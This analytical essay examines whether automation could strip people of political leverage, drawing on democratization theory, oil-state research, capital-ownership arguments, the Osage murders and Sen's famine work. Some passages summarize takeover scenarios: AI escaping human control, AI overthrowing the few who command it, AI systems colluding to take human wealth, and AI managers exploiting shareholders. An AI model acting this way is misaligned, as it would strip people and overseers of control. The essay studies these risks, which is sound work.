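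In this model, automation would matter mainly by making revolt harder. Suppose a family could expect 2 from a revolt, and surveillance and automated policing cut that to 0.8. The family already earns 1, so it will not revolt, and the elite has no reason to offer money or votes. Making everybody a hundred times richer would not change this, because the family would then earn 100 and expect only 80 from a revolt.

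In the model, the poor matter to the elite because they could revolt and take everything it owns. The model includes no strikes, and nothing in it depends on the poor being useful workers. Losing their jobs would not remove the threat of revolt and might make them more willing to carry it out. Anyone who applies the model to AI therefore has to show that automation would protect rulers from revolt as well as make workers unnecessary.

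British history gives the theory a good deal of support. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the first major reform of the vote in 1831, he told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did. His aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1832 act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s, when the country was calmer, the House of Commons resisted further reform. The 1867 act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park.

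Later work has tested the link between violence and reform more directly. In 1830, farm workers across southern England smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing Riots. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometers of each English constituency. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. A revolt against labor-saving machines thus seems to have helped extend the vote to more people, although most of the rioters were still excluded.

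Redistribution followed reform, but it may have had other causes. Inequality in England and Wales, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall in inequality to growth in the number of skilled workers. They also consider three other explanations for why the vote was extended: elites' values changed, rival elite factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably played a part, especially in winning the vote for women.

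### Winning the vote and keeping it

Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains why elites gave people the vote but not why they let people keep it, because it assumes elites can never take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson know that coups happen, but they reason that people are harder to exclude once they have voting rights and political parties. That did not protect voters in France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1849. A year later, new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and the year after that, Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup.

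In a later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy lasts when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it. That incentive depends on civil society, inequality and the structure of the economy. A coup does more damage to factories and offices that rely on skilled, cooperative workers than to farmland, so industrialists have more to lose from one than landowners do. Fully automated factories would be more like farmland in this respect, because their owners would not have to worry that repression might drive away workers.

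*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) discusses a "protective belt" around democracy of a strong civil society, the rule of law and established political parties. These can restrain a government even when a strike cannot. But they also depend on the underlying distribution of power, as the essay notes. Unions, for example, are part of civil society, and they have members and funds because people have jobs.

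In the model, the poor win the vote when their leverage is brief, because everybody knows that a promise of money will not outlast it. This is encouraging for people who expect to lose their leverage, because while they are still needed as workers, voters and taxpayers, they could insist on rights and institutions rather than payments. Those rights would help them only if they lasted after the leverage had gone. The model assumes that they would, but France's experience in 1850 puts that in doubt.

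### What rulers would stop needing

Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes the head of one AI company as saying that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Three recent works develop this concern, but they differ in how they explain what maintains the present balance.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people's work gives them political power mainly through the taxes and profits it brings in. They think governments and companies look after people for this money, and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by income tax gains from good schools and reliable courts. A technology company provides free meals and laundry because its programmers could leave. If AI does the work, these investments stop paying for themselves.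 The state will then have less reason to fund schools, even if many parents still prefer human teachers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They would see a shift toward relying on taxes from AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

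In response to the abundance argument, they agree that abundance might keep people alive and comfortable through a great loss of power, and they count that as good. But they see no natural limit to greed or competition between states, and they note that international tensions have risen during the richest period in history. A state that spends money on its population's comfort has less left for competing with other states, however rich it is.

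Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on force. Every army and police force so far has consisted of people who might refuse an order or side with a crowd, and who have relatives among the governed. A ruler who angers the public too much therefore risks losing their support. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud said in a podcast interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Automated forces would remove the risk of soldiers and police turning against the ruler, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. This argument supplies the step that the Acemoglu and Robinson model needs.

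Automated forces could serve a human ruler, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe a state that no human controls. Elections continue and people still hold every office. But politicians rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. Officials who wanted to question a decision would need another AI system to understand it. Nobody has seized power, and voters could replace every politician without changing much about how the state works.

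People's leverage over such systems is less clear. They could still threaten to cut the power or stop repairing the machines as long as those jobs needed people. Once robots did those jobs, even the officials nominally in charge would, like the worker in the bargaining example, have no contribution to withhold.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the owners of capital have always depended on other people's work and skill, and that this mutual dependence supports democratic institutions. In the 19th century, unrest threatened both the safety of European elites and the output of their factories. AI could reduce both dangers. Elites would then have no material interest in the public's health or education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income.

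Carvalho illustrates the change with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profit to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks and gardeners. It pays corporate, income, payroll and sales taxes. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make household machines that grow its food and run its home. The family would live as well as before without employing anyone, selling anything or making a transaction that the state could tax. He thinks this could happen whether or not a few companies dominated AI.

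He points out that even a feudal lord lived among the people he relied on. A steward managed the estate, a clerk kept the accounts, and peasants grew the food in return for protection. A fully automated household would be unusual by comparison. But the example also shows a weakness in the argument, because lords depended completely on peasants, and most peasants had very little power. In the bargaining formula, a lord who punished peasants for leaving pushed their outside option to zero and took nearly all the surplus. If a lord and a peasant produced 100 together and nothing apart, a peasant who kept a twentieth of the surplus got 5.

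Masters needed slaves' work too, and the need for labor coexisted with serfdom and slavery for thousands of years. That need may have made democracy possible, but other things must have mattered too. Carvalho calls the outcome he describes a tail risk, meaning an improbable but very bad possibility, and says that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

### What oil states show

The best available test of these ideas comes from rentier states, which rely on income from a resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their people's work. Drago and Laine named their series after the "resource curse", the tendency of such states to serve their people badly.

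Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to have more authoritarian governments, even after allowing for differences in income and other factors. The pattern held outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect. Ross found at least some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of education and work that lead them to demand a say. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to be autocracies.

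Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing countries with one another can mislead, because an oil state may be autocratic for reasons that predate its oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was undemocratic before it found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. In some of their tests, higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

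Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized it. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. If they are right, having oil matters less than whether rulers collect the income from it. The evidence as a whole supports a moderate claim that oil money helps autocrats stay in power, but gives much less reason to think that it turns established democracies into autocracies.

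Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. Its national oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for today's rich democracies, which, like Norway, were democratic before their new source of wealth arrived. But the comparison is limited, because oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and the government still depends heavily on working taxpayers.

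Living standards can vary widely between autocracies, even though people have little say in any of them. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Oman's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Irwin and colleagues that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

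Eibl and Hertog argue that the same income per person produced a welfare state in Oman and misery in Equatorial Guinea because only Oman's ruler had cause to be afraid. The sultan came to power during an armed rebellion and had good reason to win people over, whereas the rulers of Equatorial Guinea could ignore the public. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect nearly every plot and put down an uprising with drones. They add that rulers who give benefits out of fear can withdraw them once they are no longer afraid.

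AI could weaken people's political power more than oil has, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, all of whom AI might replace. But the effect could also be smaller, because many oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived. AI is developing fastest in countries where most people are well educated, and one of the two leaders, the United States, is a long-established democracy.

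### Institutions without leverage

In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes two opposing views of what would happen if people lost their economic leverage. In the first, democracy and welfare are a "thin veneer" over a balance of threats and would disappear if that balance did. In the second, which he calls "deep utopia", people care deeply about one another's welfare, and scarcity is the main thing that has kept them from acting on it. Optimists can point to a long rise in charity and redistribution. Leicht concedes that this rise continued even as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have weakened ordinary people's position.

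His own view lies between the two. He expects welfare systems and elections to keep working for some time after full automation, because laws and habits change slowly, and then to decay. People now support welfare partly because they can imagine needing it themselves, and a small class of owners would no longer imagine that. He cites the recent American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that a very rich country will cancel even small and useful payments to people who have no power to insist on them. If institutions did decay, those who lost out could no longer use strikes or boycotts to restore them. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, similarly allows that democracies might survive without needing their voters, but thinks this arrangement would be fragile and rest largely on inertia.

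Foreign aid is an imperfect parallel because its recipients cannot vote in American elections. The unemployed citizens of an automated democracy could vote, and politicians would have a strong reason to protect benefits that most voters lived on. Leicht has to assume that elections would lose their power over time, which is possible, but the aid cuts are not evidence of it.

Critics of the leverage argument also object that law and democracy do more than confirm what owners already control. A company's ownership of its data centers depends on the law, and a legislature can tax the company, break it up or nationalize it. Governments collect taxes under threat of force, so they do not have to rely on the company's generosity. A forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues argues that most people do not live in fear of their neighbors, who could easily overpower them and take their belongings, because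 a legal system protects them.

This objection is strong against the idea that whoever owns the machines automatically rules, but weaker against the claim that the law itself might change. People today rely for protection on millions of others who are in the same position and want the same rules. If AI systems did the work of the police, the courts and the tax office, legal rights would depend on who controlled those systems. A legislature could use them to tax any company it liked, but if a company controlled them, it could decide whether to pay.

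Governments spend heavily on children and pensioners, although neither group does much paid work. This is the most familiar counterexample to a simple link between work and rights. Part of the explanation fits the leverage theory, since children will become workers and have parents who vote, while pensioners vote in large numbers and working people expect to grow old. Leicht observes that existing welfare systems treat time without work as a period before or after a career.

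The theory has more trouble explaining why many countries give legal rights and support to people with severe disabilities who will never hold a job. This suggests that societies protect people partly because of moral beliefs. But the people protected this way are a minority, and most adults' work is still needed. Nobody has seen whether the same beliefs would hold if almost everyone depended on them and a few owners, or the AI systems themselves, controlled the resources.

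### Whether the public would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as passive. He says Kulveit and his co-authors describe how each loss of influence leads to another but neglect how people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm workers in the Swing Riots. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

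The New Republic (2026) is more pessimistic about those workers. Knowledge workers seldom think of themselves as labor until they lose their jobs, and by then they have no workplace to organize in. Tech workers also had little tradition of organizing, and the first certified bargaining union at a major American tech company dates only from 2022.

Timing probably matters more than skill. The writers who went on strike in 2023 had power because studios could not produce new scripts without them. Once AI could write scripts that audiences liked, a strike by the same people would not stop production. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while people are still needed, but few of them may feel the danger then. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to contain a revolt. Their account would be wrong if a large movement formed before such forces existed and won lasting limits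 on how governments could use them.

Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. He expects the European Union, with its stronger employment protections and social insurance, to absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's Communist Party to keep tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Some populations might then keep real political influence while others lost it. Drago and Laine would answer that states cannot freely choose their arrangements. In their reading of ancient history, scarce bronze weapons favored small warrior elites, until cheaper iron let states arm much of the population and power spread more widely. If AI reverses that change, a country that accepts slower growth or a weaker army to keep its people powerful will have to compete with countries that do not.

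## Whether owning capital would protect people

People whose work nobody needs can still live on rent, interest and dividends, as many retired people and heirs do now. Some writers on AI hope that everyone could eventually do this, with AI systems doing the work while people own the data centers, robots and companies and live on the profits. Economists call people who live this way rentiers, and their income can grow with the economy even if they do no work. Ownership also seems to bring some leverage, since shareholders can vote out a board and landlords can refuse to renew a lease.

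Most people today own far too little capital to live off it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the many proposals for spreading ownership by how much control over capital each would give citizens. But even if everyone started with a generous stake, they would still have to hold on to it as the economy changed, and courts would still have to honor their ownership.

### How owners could lose control of a growing economy

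The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people would lose economic control even if they owned all the capital at the start and nobody took any of it by force. He compares them to the European landed aristocracy. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled the governments and owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. Canals, railways and factories needed huge investments, which landowners were ideally placed to supply. Yet within one or two centuries, the aristocrats had little influence.

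One reason, in Millidge's account, is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Farmland gave a predictable return, while a factory might fail completely or earn enough to pay for five more. A man who began with a small loan and one mill could reinvest his profits until he was richer than the local earl. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of assets in the same way, perhaps including ownership of artificial minds. People who own most of today's houses, land and company shares might own little of the most valuable capital later.

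Owning a little of everything may not protect people in an economic upheaval. An index fund buys shares in all large listed companies, but much of the growth in an upheaval comes from firms too new to be in any index. No fund manages to invest in every startup, even in Silicon Valley, and some of the fastest-growing firms barely need investors, so their founders keep most of the gains. An investor who owns shares in every established company may mainly own the companies that are falling behind.

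Owners also find it hard to charge newcomers the full value of the capital they supply. Suppose one landlord owns three identical data centers, and three AI-run companies each want to rent one. The first company would pay up to $10 million, the second $8 million and the third $6 million. If the landlord has to set a single rent, $6 million brings in the most, for a total of $18 million. The centers are worth $24 million to the tenants, so the tenants keep a quarter of the value even though the landlord is a monopolist. To collect all of it, the landlord would have to know the most each tenant would pay and charge each a different rent.

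Millidge argues that feudal landlords came close to this because they knew what a field would yield and their tenants had nowhere else to go. They knew much less about what a factory on the same field would earn. Industrialists did know, and kept most of the extra earnings. Human investors dealing with AI-run companies in unfamiliar industries would probably be at a similar disadvantage.

Ownership also brings less control than it appears to. A typical shareholder has small stakes in hundreds of companies and no time to study any of them, while managers know the staff, the accounts and the customers. AI managers would widen this gap if they worked faster than any human and coordinated well with one another. People could then lose control of their companies long before they lost ownership. This is Millidge's most persuasive point, because it would apply even if AI systems never owned anything.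 Reliably aligned AI managers would remove much of the danger, because they would serve shareholders faithfully rather than exploit their ignorance.

### What a small leak does over time

Millidge concludes that owners can keep their share of a changing economy only if they capture all the new value. Suppose that in each round of investment 1% of the original owners' share leaks to newcomers. After n rounds they have

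share = 0.99^n

With a leak of 1% per round, the owners' share falls to half its starting level after about 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 230. With a leak of 10%, it takes about 7 rounds and 22 rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. At the 1% rate, owners would lose half their share in about 69 years if a round took a year, but in less than six years if it took a month.

A falling share does not make the owners poorer as long as the economy grows faster than their share shrinks. If the economy grows by 5% each round, after 69 rounds it is about 29 times as large, and the owners' half is worth more than 14 times what they started with. Millidge accepts this, and the future he expects is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

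The 1% example assumes that owners lose 1% of everything they have in each round, including their old wealth. If newcomers capture only 1% of the new wealth, the owners' share shrinks more slowly. In an economy that doubles every round, it would fall by half a percent a round and take 138 doublings to halve. By then the economy would be more than 10^41 times its original size, far beyond any sensible forecast. But if newcomers capture half of all new wealth, the original owners' share falls below half after three doublings and to about a tenth after eight.

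The argument therefore requires a large share of value to go to newcomers rather than incumbents. Millidge believes this happens, and says that incumbents today probably capture less than half of the total value. He gives no measurement for this, so much of the argument depends on whether history shows newcomers displacing old wealth that quickly.

If the newcomers are human founders, wealth changes hands but humanity's total share stays the same. For that wealth to pass to AI systems, they must be able to hold property, which present law does not allow. A ban on AI ownership might be hard to enforce, because an AI could run a company for a human owner who only signs the papers. Millidge would go further and prevent the creation of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little commercial reason to build them, though he doubts that anyone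 can prevent it forever.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Britain industrialized first, so its aristocrats should be a good test of Millidge's comparison. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) examined probate records, which give the value of a person's estate at death, for about three thousand hereditary peers. They found that the peers' economic decline began only after the First World War, when Britain had been industrial for about a century. Although farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, peers' average wealth rose after inflation over the same period and kept pace with output per person.

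The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million. Other rich people lost ground too, as the richest 1%'s share of British wealth fell from around 70% at the start of the century to less than 20% by the early 1980s. The government raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40% after the First World War, and to 80% by 1950. Bond and Morton think part of the recorded fall in peers' wealth reflects tax avoidance, because probate values leave out gifts and trusts. Even so, in most years the average peer remained several times richer than the average member of the richest 1%.

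This history does not fit Millidge's explanation well. The peers had survived competition from factory owners for generations, and their decline coincided with heavy taxation after a mass war. That fits the link Scheve and Stasavage found between mass mobilization and inheritance taxes. The order of events also suggests that losing political power contributed to the peers' loss of wealth. They were still about as rich as ever when the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. The tax increases that hit them hardest came afterwards, and within a few decades of the Act they had lost much of their wealth.

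The study leaves out land held under family settlements, which was the core of many estates. Each peer could also keep up with the average Briton while peers as a group owned a shrinking share of the country's wealth, because the population was growing. Britain's population grew by about three-quarters between 1861 and 1911, and the number of AI systems could grow much faster. National income tables may not be a better guide to the group's share. *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2017) omits urban property and non-agricultural investments from its estimates of landed income, so a landowner who moved money from farms into railways would look poorer. Revolutionary governments in France and Russia seized aristocratic estates outright, which also has little to do with leaks.

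### Whether existing owners would become entrenched

Other writers fear that AI would stop wealth from changing hands. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, begins by observing that talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money from Bezos than SpaceX had from Musk, but SpaceX became far more successful. Skilled people with little money can beat rich rivals because the best people are rare, hard to recognize and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most.

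Investors today have to find gifted founders and give up part of the company to get them. AI would end that need because a company can copy a program. Once one AI system was an outstanding engineer, anybody who could afford the computing could run a thousand copies of it. People without money would then have nothing to offer that the rich could not already buy, so the ranking of people by wealth at the time of automation could become permanent.

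Laine agrees that people might live very well in such a world. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gifts could reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. An economy that doubled every few months would get there within several years. But he worries that nobody outside the wealthy class could ever again gain enough power to change how society works.

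In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the gap to last and widen. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra equipment earned less and less without more workers to use it. They think he will probably be right once robots can use it instead.

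Inequality would start from a high level. Economists measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, because the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half of the country owns 1%. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which isn't used to make chips or robots.

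Small differences in returns would then add up. Suppose one family is ten times as rich as another, and its wealth grows by 10% a year while the other's grows by 7%. After a century, the first family is about 160 times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel expect differences like this to persist because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

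Millidge agrees with Trammell and Patel that ordinary investors cannot buy into the fastest-growing companies, but they draw opposite conclusions. Millidge expects new companies to overtake the old owners. Trammell and Patel reply, in effect, that such turnover happens because human founders own part of what they build, and that it will end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down." Which outcome follows depends on who owns the AI that starts a company. The profits add to an existing fortune if an investor owns the AI, but not if the AI can own itself or keep what it earns. The difference may hardly matter to the poorer half of Americans, who own 1% of the shares.

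Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital, which would need international agreement because owners could move their investments more easily than now. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can send all new investment to the other. Doubling the amount there would take about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but no more than a year if it earns 100%. Still, they think redistribution should become politically easier if democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work.

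### Whether property law would last

All of these forecasts assume that courts in a transformed world will still enforce titles and contracts much as they do now. Ben Thompson finds this implausible in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He says it would be odd for AI to acquire such fantastic abilities yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that AI would escape control altogether. If abundance does arrive, he expects people's understanding of property to change considerably. He also asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they meet everyone's material needs.

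Thompson offers this as a reason not to worry about entrenched wealth, and it does weaken that worry. But a change large enough to cancel a billionaire's claim to a galaxy could also cancel a retired teacher's pension. People who rely on ownership for protection need at least some of today's law to survive. Thompson himself says in a footnote that he is working hard to build up capital for his daughter.

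In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists what Trammell and Patel have to assume, including that humans go on holding most capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outthink them, and that everyone respects private property without limit. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a human property claim against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz also notes that the heavy wealth tax Trammell and Patel propose would itself be a mild breach of property rights.

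In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten considers many ways Laine's forecast could fail. AI systems with good values might level out inequality themselves, though he doubts companies or governments would build AI that put its own moral judgment above their orders. He finds it "pretty likely" that voters would tax away extreme fortunes once the economy no longer depended on capitalists. He also thinks saving could create new inequalities. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, somebody who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, while a neighbor who spent it all would have only the next payment.

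In January 2026, Alexander called rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst case under such rule is owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, who has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* adds that owning a slightly smaller moon than a neighbor would mainly hurt people's pride. This is a good answer to concerns about envy, but the recipient of a moon is secure only if the galaxy's owner cannot take it back.

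One of Alexander's scenarios does bear on standing. He imagines rich people ruling separate colony worlds and competing for residents by offering better conditions. If residents could move, rulers would have to treat them well enough to keep them. But to move, residents would need a ship, a ruler who let them leave and another who let them in.

Borretti's account of political power suggests why owning capital might be weak protection. He argues that a group has power if it can coordinate its members and can either use force or withhold vital work. Ownership is not one of these conditions, and once AI systems did both the work and the fighting, power would lie with the few people who gave them orders. Borretti expects those people to be overthrown by their own AI sooner or later, so even the greatest fortunes might not last. He offers older people as a counterexample. They are the most powerful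 group in every Western country although many have no job, and he suggests that this is because the people with jobs and guns do not want chaos.

Guive Assadi argues that human owners could be safe if AI systems also owned property. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi says he thinks the main reason they do not is that every other owner in America would then wonder who was next, and people would stop investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that this would hold even if AI had no use for human work and people were "pure rentiers".

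Assadi says his argument would fail if one AI became so powerful that it didn't need others, if AI systems could coordinate well enough not to need property rights, or if they agreed to respect only one another's property. He thinks the sudden takeoff that could produce a single dominant AI is unlikely, and puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%. His plan also has a drawback that follows from Millidge's argument. AI systems that could own property would have a reason to protect human titles, but they could also receive the leak. People might keep everything they owned and still end up with a tiny share of the economy. Zvi expects this, and adds that if humans did not lose their wealth fast enough, AI systems might agree to take it while continuing to respect each other's.

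### The Osage and their oil

In the 1920s, members of the Osage Nation of Oklahoma had something close to what optimists hope AI will give everyone, a large income that did not depend on their work. The Osage Allotment Act of 1906 divided the surface of their reservation among 2,229 tribal members but kept the oil and gas beneath it in common, with the federal government as trustee. Each member received a headright, an equal share of the income. David Grann reports in *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) that the tribe took in more than $30 million in 1923. That comes to about $13,000 per headright, roughly ten times what a typical American worker earned a year.

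Many Osage could not spend the money as they chose. A 1921 federal law limited adults without a certificate of competency to $1,000 a quarter, less than a third of a headright's income in 1923. Local courts also appointed guardians, usually white businessmen or lawyers, to manage the affairs of people they considered incompetent. Grann writes that full-blooded Osage almost always got a guardian, while those of mixed ancestry rarely did. A guardian could oversee every purchase down to the toothpaste, and some resold goods to their wards at inflated prices. According to a government study that Grann cites, guardians stole at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts before 1925.

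Others killed for the money, because outsiders generally could not buy a headright but could inherit one. In 1921 a gunman shot Anna Brown, an Osage woman, and in 1923 a bomb killed her sister Rita Smith. Their surviving sister, Mollie, stood to inherit much of the family's wealth. She was married to Ernest Burkhart, whose uncle, the rancher William Hale, had planned the killings. The official count of murders in these years is 24, but Grann argues the real number was much higher. Local investigators achieved little, and the tribal council asked the federal government for help in 1923. Hale and Burkhart eventually received life sentences.

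Congress responded in February 1925 by barring people without Indian ancestry from inheriting the headrights of Osage who were at least half Indian by descent. It also barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim. But the ancestry rule exempted existing marriages, so it would not have disqualified a husband like Burkhart.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* disputes a scenario in which people receive claims to resources in space and the wealthy then buy up those claims. It points out that letting people trade the claims is a design choice. Banning sales would prevent that kind of buyout. But the Osage could not easily sell their headrights either, and the restriction left marriage, guardianship and murder as the main ways for outsiders to get the money.

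The Osage case is also a problem for Assadi's argument. Courts and officials let outsiders plunder the Osage for years, while oil companies kept drilling. White Oklahomans had no reason to fear for their own farms, because the law had already put the Osage in a separate category. A legal system run by AI could do the same to humans. It might even present the restrictions as protection, because AI systems would probably be better investors than most people. Trammell and Patel themselves suggest that a limit on spending might be necessary to stop people from running down the assets they live on. A limit that voters set for everyone is very different from a guardian whom a court imposes on one race, but it would still take some control away from the owner.

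The parallel has limits. The Osage were a tiny minority in a country that had long written laws for them without their consent, whereas humans now write all the laws and would have to lose that power before AIs could do the same to them. The people who robbed the Osage were also human, so their greed and racism are not evidence of what an AI would want. And the Osage did not lose everything. They still own the oil and gas beneath their land, and in 1999 they sued the federal government for mismanaging the income. In 2011 the government agreed to pay $380 million, or about $170,000 per headright before legal costs. Their title had survived and won them substantial compensation, but nearly everyone who had lived through the 1920s had died by then.

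## Depending on an income that AI systems or their owners allocate

Few people own enough capital to live on, so if wages disappeared, most would depend on payments from a government, a company or an AI system. A very rich economy could afford generous payments, but people might not receive them. Research on famine has found that people can starve while others nearby have plenty to eat.

### How people go hungry when there is food

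In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the amount of food in a country does not show who can get it. He looked at each person's *entitlement*, meaning everything the person can legally obtain. This depends on what the person owns, including the ability to work, and on what employers, markets and the state will give in exchange for it. A person starves if none of these exchanges yields enough food.

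For somebody with only one thing to sell, Sen's measure of the food within reach comes to

F = q × p / p_f

where q is the amount the person sells, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. Suppose a laborer works 25 days a month for 2 rupees a day, and rice costs 1 rupee a kilogram. A month's work buys 50 kilograms. If the price of rice triples, it buys less than 17. If nobody is hiring, it buys nothing, however full the shops are. A sharecropper, who receives part of the harvest instead of a wage, has some protection against high prices because the rice is already in the house.

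Sen counts unemployment benefits and pensions as entitlements, but he does not count charity. A rich neighbor may feed a starving family, but the family cannot demand the meal. By the same test, a monthly payment from an AI company is an entitlement only if a court would order the company to keep paying.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's best-known case is the famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry estimated that about 1.5 million people died. Sen thought the inquiry's own method implied about 3 million deaths, and Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* gives a range of 2 to 3 million.

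The inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen went back to its figures and found that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. It was 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Even per person, the combined supply of rice and wheat was about 9% higher than in 1941.

The price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13–14 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 rupees by the following August. Farm wages in Bengal had risen by a quarter since 1939, but grain prices had nearly quadrupled, so a day's work bought about a third as much grain as before. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta and died there in front of well-stocked shops. The police who guarded the shops were enforcing the law, and Sen stresses that people could starve without anyone breaking it.

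Most of Calcutta's workers had enough to eat. The government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million of them and their families, because the city produced over half of India's war supplies. This fits the theory that states look after the people they need. But the state also needed farm laborers to grow the next year's rice, and being needed did not save them. Although their work was essential over a year, the state could easily do without any one of them for a season, and they could not bargain together.

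Sen probably understated the shortage. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda points out in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* that even a normal harvest gave Bengal less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent, so a modest shortfall could be disastrous. Officials insisted that merchants were hoarding rice, but the 2,850 officers they sent to search about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah in August 1943 found very little. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice. Other critics think the harvest statistics are too poor to support Sen's calculations.

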